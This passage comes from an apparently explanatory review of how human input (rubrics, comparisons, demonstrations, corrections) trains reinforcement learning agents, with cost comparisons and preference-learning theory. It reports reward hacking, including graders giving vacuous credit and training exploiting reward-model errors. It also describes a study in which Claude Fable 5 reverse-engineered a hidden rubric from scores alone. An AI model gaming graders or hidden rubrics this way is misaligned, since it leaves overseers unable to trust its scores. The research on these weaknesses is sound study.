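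The results come from a single training run, and Surge AI sells expert data, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The researchers also didn't train the same model on the same prompts with machine-written rubrics, so the study can't show how much of the gain required experts. It is still good evidence that a fairly small set of expert rubrics can improve a model.

### Graders that give credit for nothing

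Separate criteria make grading easier, but they don't make the grader reliable. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which the grader gives high marks for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. Marks could stay high even after the researchers deleted that information from the answer. Correcting one such mistake sometimes meant that training would discourage an answer it would otherwise have encouraged. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a different kind of rubric to reduce reward hacking when training models for medicine.

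Model graders have some of the same weaknesses as human raters. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* notes that model graders favour longer answers and their own writing, and that they struggle to judge answers to problems they can't solve. Grading is therefore still limited by what the rater can recognise, even when a model replaces people. A rubric can help by including the correct answer, so that the grader only has to look for it, but someone has to know that answer first.

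Keeping the rubric secret isn't much protection either. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write instructions for generating poems, which a judge scored against a hidden rubric. The agents saw only the scores. In one run, Claude Fable 5 tested different styles, looked for features that high-scoring poems shared and removed them one at a time to see how the scores changed. With 1,000 scores, it closed 91% of the gap between instructions written with no guidance and instructions written with access to the rubric. Reinforcement learning is less deliberate, but it receives many more scores, so it could also find what a hidden rubric rewards.

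### Meta's graders and the expert originals

In September 2026 Meta researchers tested whether AI graders recognise expert writing. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that AI judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models did the writing and judging. When a judge used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written, the replacement scored higher every time.

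The rubrics rewarded breadth and fluent prose, and penalized deliberate omissions. A model trained on these rubrics would learn to write more of what people call "AI slop".

Meta uses expert writing to correct the rubrics. The researchers collect passages by experts, generate machine-written alternatives and revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages score higher. They then train a model on the new rubrics, look for weaknesses in its writing and repeat the process. In a small trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, the machine's text initially scored 4.2 points higher than the experts' on the papers held back for testing. After seven rounds of revising the instructions, the experts' text scored 2.76 points higher.

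This requires very little extra work from experts, because they have already written the papers and nobody has to compare or grade anything. But it assumes that the published version is always better. A rubric could also end up rewarding signs of human authorship that have nothing to do with quality, as one Minecraft team's reward model probably did.

Human readers' preferences provide some evidence that the rubrics capture more than that. The researchers used the rubrics to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, then compared sections it wrote for their own papers with sections by the original model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's sections in 16 of 18 comparisons. In a similar test on short stories, readers preferred the trained model's stories in 19 of 20.

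Those 38 judgements are the only human evidence, and 18 of them came from the researchers themselves. They show fairly clearly that the model improved, but each compared the trained model with its untrained version, so none tested whether it writes as well as an expert. The claim that it comes close depends on Meta's own rubrics, under which it scored 9.6 on a scale where human writing scores 10. On Wikipedia articles, the trained model scored only 4.0 even under those rubrics, up from 2.7 before training, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without any of this training. Meta attributes the weak result partly to the limits of the model that did the grading during training.

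## What each kind of human input saved and what it cost

The human work in these cases ranged from 15 minutes of pressing buttons to thousands of hours of paid reading. The table gives one example from each of the eight. Figures marked with an asterisk don't measure working time, so they can't be compared with the others.

| Example | Human input | Labels or hours | What it saved | What people still wrote by hand | What limited the result |
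|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's simulated driver | A reward with nine terms | Not reported* | Recordings of human driving | The simulator, the terms and the ranges of their weights | Few tasks have such a fast and realistic simulator |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | Comparisons of short clips | About 900 in under an hour | A reward that took two hours to write | Rules for choosing clips | People have to keep judging as the robot changes |
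| Atari bowling | Praise and criticism during play | About 1,000 scores in 15 minutes, after ten minutes of practice | Tens of millions of steps, after which other algorithms still failed | A rule for crediting late scores | Each throw needs a visible result within seconds |
| Minecraft diamond (Video PreTraining) | Recordings of play | 1,962 paid hours, plus about 70,000 hours of online video* | Exploration that an untrained agent almost never managed | A reward for each item on the way | 14 billion more steps of play |
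| DeepMind's virtual house | Marks for progress and mistakes | 5.1 million marks on about 30,000 hours of recordings* | More demonstrations, which had stopped helping | Rules for creating examples of wrong behaviour | People mark what looks like progress at the time |
| Robot assembly (HIL-SERL) | Demonstrations and takeovers | 1 to 2.5 hours of supervision for most tasks | Failed trials and reward shaping | A small penalty for gripper movements | Constant attention, and results that varied between teams |
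| REvolve's simulated driver | Comparisons of videos, with tick-box comments | 1,400 comparisons of about 27 hours of video* | An expert's tuning of the reward | The task description and the feedback form | Two weeks of training on 16 graphics processors |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | Comparisons of summaries | 64,832 comparisons over thousands of hours | A model ten times larger | Detailed instructions for labellers | Errors in the reward model that training exploits |

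The savings can't be ranked because each team measured them against a different baseline. The bowling researchers used published results for other algorithms, while OpenAI compared its backflip with one trained on a single reward that the same team had written. Apple didn't also train its driver on human recordings, so nobody knows how much work the recordings would have saved.

The backflip and the summaries both used human comparisons, but the summaries needed 72 times as many, and each comparison took about 30 times as long. The summary model had to learn what makes a good summary of any Reddit post, whereas the robot had to learn one movement.

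### Treating every input as a choice

Jeon and colleagues' formula gives one way to compare such different inputs, because it treats each as a choice that is evidence about an unknown reward. The learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward *r* and updates it after the person chooses option *c*:

new probability of r ∝ old probability of r × exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

The sum runs over all the options the person had, and β is again the person's reliability.

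For some inputs, the designer has to work out which options the person was choosing between. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the formula compares the robot's planned movement with standing still. For criticism, Jeon and colleagues suggest that the person preferred the behaviour they had expected to what they saw. This would explain why people in the virtual dog experiment scored the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before. Even a hand-written reward is a choice from all the formulas the designer could have written.

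Suppose a robot has to carry a plate past a rug. It can cross the rug quickly, go round it quickly or cross it slowly. The household might care most about speed, a clean rug or a steady plate, and the robot starts by considering these equally likely. Each possible reward gives +1 to the matching route, −1 to the other two and 0 for standing still. With β at 1, the probabilities change as follows:

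| What the person does | Options | Speed | Clean rug | Steady plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Prefers a clip of going round to one of crossing quickly | Two clips | 8% | 59% | 33% |
| Demonstrates going round | Three routes | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Stops the robot as it crosses quickly | Stop it or let it continue | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| Stops the robot, then leads it round | Stop it or let it continue, then three routes | 4% | 84% | 11% |

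The second row comes from how often each kind of person would prefer the clip of going round. Someone who wants a clean rug would prefer it 88% of the time, someone who wants speed 12%, and someone who wants a steady plate 50%, because they would dislike both clips equally. Dividing each figure by the total of 150% gives the new probabilities.

The comparison gives no information about the steady plate, because both clips are equally bad for it. The demonstration gives some, because the person could have crossed slowly and didn't. Stopping the robot shows that it was doing something wrong, but not what it should do instead. A takeover shows both. The last row multiplies the probabilities of the two choices, which assumes they are independent once the reward is known.

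*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 real users to test what software could learn from when people took over from a robot and what they did next. The software assumed that people preferred their own corrections to what the robot had planned. For the timing, it assumed, for example, that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in. The corrected movements were better for working out the person's goal, and the timing was good for predicting corrections. Using both worked well for both purposes, even with people whose corrections weren't in the training data. The study did not test whether robots trained this way would perform better.

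### Trusting the person too much

The numbers in the example depend on β, which the robot has to estimate or assume. Suppose the household wants speed, but the person demonstrating goes round the rug out of habit. If the robot assumes a β of 0.3, it gives speed a probability of 26% and a clean rug 48%. If it assumes a β of 3, it gives speed only 0.2% and a clean rug 99.5%, so one careless demonstration has almost ruled out the right answer.

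Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating people's reliability (β) did more harm than underestimating it, and proved why. When someone makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward fits their choices as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. Underestimating β still leaves the learner uncertain for longer, which may mean asking more questions.

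The researchers suggest estimating β by first asking people to give feedback for a reward the robot already knows. In their experiments, five responses for each of four known rewards were enough to improve learning. They tested the approach with simulated people in grid worlds and also ran a study with real people.

A model of the same person may also need a different β for each kind of input, because steering a robot arm smoothly is harder than choosing between two videos of it. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people performed poorly, comparisons could be more informative than demonstrations, even if people were equally unreliable at both.

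### What theory proves about learning from preferences

A preference contains less information than a reward, so it seems that an agent should need more practice to learn from preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that under certain conditions it doesn't. They put a layer of software between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

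1. The software keeps a set of candidate rewards that fit the person's answers so far.
2. When the algorithm needs a reward for an attempt, the software checks whether the candidates nearly agree on it.
3. If they do, it returns their value without asking anyone.
4. If they don't, it asks the person several times to compare the attempt with a fixed reference attempt, then converts the share of wins into a reward.

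For example, if the new attempt wins 73% of the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward about one point higher than the reference's.

The algorithm then finds a nearly optimal policy with the same number of environment steps as its guarantee requires when it receives rewards directly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

d² / (α² × g²)

d measures how complicated the set of possible rewards is, g is the error in the reward that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. The number of questions doesn't have to rise if the algorithm needs more practice for other reasons.

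The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the shape of the curve is known and that the curve is never flat. If the shape is unknown, identifying the best policy can be impossible even with only two candidates.

The same problem can arise if the person always picks the better attempt. Someone who always prefers a completed drive to a parked car, and a parked car to a crash, gives the same answers whether they consider a crash ten times or a thousand times as bad as not arriving. But those two views imply very different limits on acceptable risk. The Bradley-Terry formula relies on people's occasional inconsistency to estimate how large the differences are.

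People can also have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single reward can explain. For these cases, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. They show how to find one with methods developed for two-player games.

### Why the bound doesn't settle the human cost

Under this result, learning from preferences needs no extra practice, but the bound on questions can still be very large. Wang and colleagues give separate bounds on episodes and questions for small environments. In a grid with 100 squares, four actions and 20-step episodes, the bound on questions is at least 20 times the bound on episodes, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

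Longer attempts make this worse. With the Bradley-Terry formula and up to one point of reward per step, moving from five-step to ten-step attempts can multiply the bound by about 22,000. When one attempt is far better than another, people almost always choose it, so their answers give little information about how much better it is. The bound is a worst case, and real learners may need far fewer questions, but it is another reason to compare short clips.

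The theory also measures human effort by the number of questions rather than the time they take. A thousand questions take a little over an hour at four seconds each, but 33 hours at two minutes each. The count leaves out time spent writing instructions, training labellers and waiting for the next clip.

The proof also treats repeated answers to the same question as independent. A person who sees the same pair of clips 50 times will probably remember their first answer and repeat it, so the share of times each clip wins will not show how much better one is than the other. Asking 50 different people would avoid this, but only if they all want the same thing.

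### Studies that compare several kinds of input

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback on ten tasks, mostly simulated robots and driving. All the people were simulated. For each kind of feedback, a program supplied about 10,000 examples:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations
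- comparisons between two such groups

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. The two kinds of description generally worked best, although demonstrations did better on a swimming task. When the researchers added errors, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons got worse faster than those learned from descriptions.

A learned reward that closely matched the true one did not always train a better agent. On one task, a simulated humanoid performed almost as well as an expert even though its learned reward correlated poorly with the true reward. Combining all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on one running task but was no better than average on another.

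The comparison matches the kinds of feedback by number of examples rather than by human time. Recording 10,000 demonstrations would take far longer than giving 10,000 ratings. The descriptions are even less realistic, because a program produced them by grouping similar situations and averaging their true rewards, which a person would struggle to do. The study is therefore good evidence about how much a learner can get from each kind of feedback, but weak evidence about which kind takes the least human time.

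Simulated people are also more consistent than real ones. In Kharyal and colleagues' study, the eight participants often gave different ratings to recordings with similar returns. Agents trained on these ratings did slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

Several studies support starting with demonstrations and then using comparisons. In simulated tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more informative once the robot had a rough estimate of the reward. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes an algorithm that follows this order and accounts for how well people can answer each question. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tested a similar method with real users, who thought the robot learned what they wanted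 better than one trained by a standard method that used only demonstrations.

A few demonstrations may be enough. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, which mostly used simulated comparisons, a fifth of the recordings (usually one playthrough) improved performance significantly on the games that benefited from demonstrations. But the poor Enduro player's recordings made that agent worse, and Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest starting with comparisons instead if the person can't do the task well.

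*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses comparisons to fill gaps in demonstrations. A person guiding a robot with a mug of coffee might avoid a laptop but forget to keep the mug away from people. The software detects which aspects the person neglected, discards what it inferred about them and asks for comparisons that focus on them. It also tells the person what to pay attention to.

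In simulation, the software's revised starting beliefs improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method when there were few questions. In a study with people, the revised beliefs and the explanations each made the learned reward significantly more accurate, and they worked better together.

People can find a quicker way of giving input more demanding than a slower one. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested three ways for people to tell an assistive robot what they wanted after watching videos of it: a questionnaire, spoken or written comments, and comparisons. The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and the comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds, but participants found the comments less mentally and physically demanding. They found comparisons more demanding than comments on every measure. These results don't show how well a robot would learn from each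 kind of input.

Giving each method the same amount of human time makes comparisons fairer, because it counts the time people spend understanding a question as well as answering it. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave ten experienced users 21 minutes with each of two comparison tools.

The learning algorithm can matter as much as the kind of input. In Luo and colleagues' ReF-HIL experiments, real operators gave four methods the same 20 demonstrations of a plug-insertion task and then corrected the robot as it practised. Two methods ended with a 0% success rate, one with 5% and ReF-HIL with 92%. The researchers probably knew their own method best, so the comparison may favour it, but a team that tried only one of the weaker methods could easily have concluded that human corrections don't help.

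### When each kind of input is the better choice

No study has tested a general rule for choosing between these methods, but the cases suggest where each is likely to be worth using.

If a program can reliably check success and the agent already succeeds fairly often, people may not need to judge or demonstrate anything, and their time is better spent on the check and the practice environment. Self-play in Go is the clearest example. If success is very rare, as when an agent has to find a diamond in Minecraft, demonstrations are usually the best place to start. Rewards for partial progress can also work, as they did for OpenAI Five, but they require more expertise and give the agent more ways to hack the reward.

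When a program can't check success, the best kind of human input depends on whether people can do the task or only recognise when it is done well. Almost anyone can choose the better of two clips of a one-legged robot attempting a backflip, even though nobody could easily demonstrate one by controlling every joint. Live scoring is a good alternative if each action has a quick, visible result, although the Tetris results suggest switching later to the task's own reward, if it has one.

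Longer attempts may contain both good and bad parts, so marking the moments when they go right or wrong gives the learner more information than comparing whole attempts. If most people can't recognise a good result, as with medical advice, an expert has to provide a reference answer or grading criteria.

A person who can take over is especially valuable with a real robot, because its mistakes can break things. Takeovers are less useful when the movement is too fast to correct, such as flipping an object in a pan. If the robot fails in only a few predictable ways, software such as AutoSERL can handle the takeovers using a recorded demonstration.

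Fast simulation makes it practical to write a reward by trial and error, whether a person or a language model writes it. People can then spend their time watching the trained policies and pointing out what the reward left out, as the expert did in Gran Turismo. Trial and error would be much slower on a physical robot. At HIL-SERL's usual training time of 1 to 2.5 hours per policy, a round of 16 candidate rewards would take 16 to 40 hours on one robot, and someone might have to supervise all of it.

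The best choice also depends on how often a team expects to reuse the work. Recordings and hand-written rewards can help train many agents, but an operator has to supervise HIL-SERL again for each task, and a reward model may need new labels for each agent. An hour of comparisons may be the quickest way to teach a robot one backflip, while a team that trains new agents every week may save more time by writing a good reward once.
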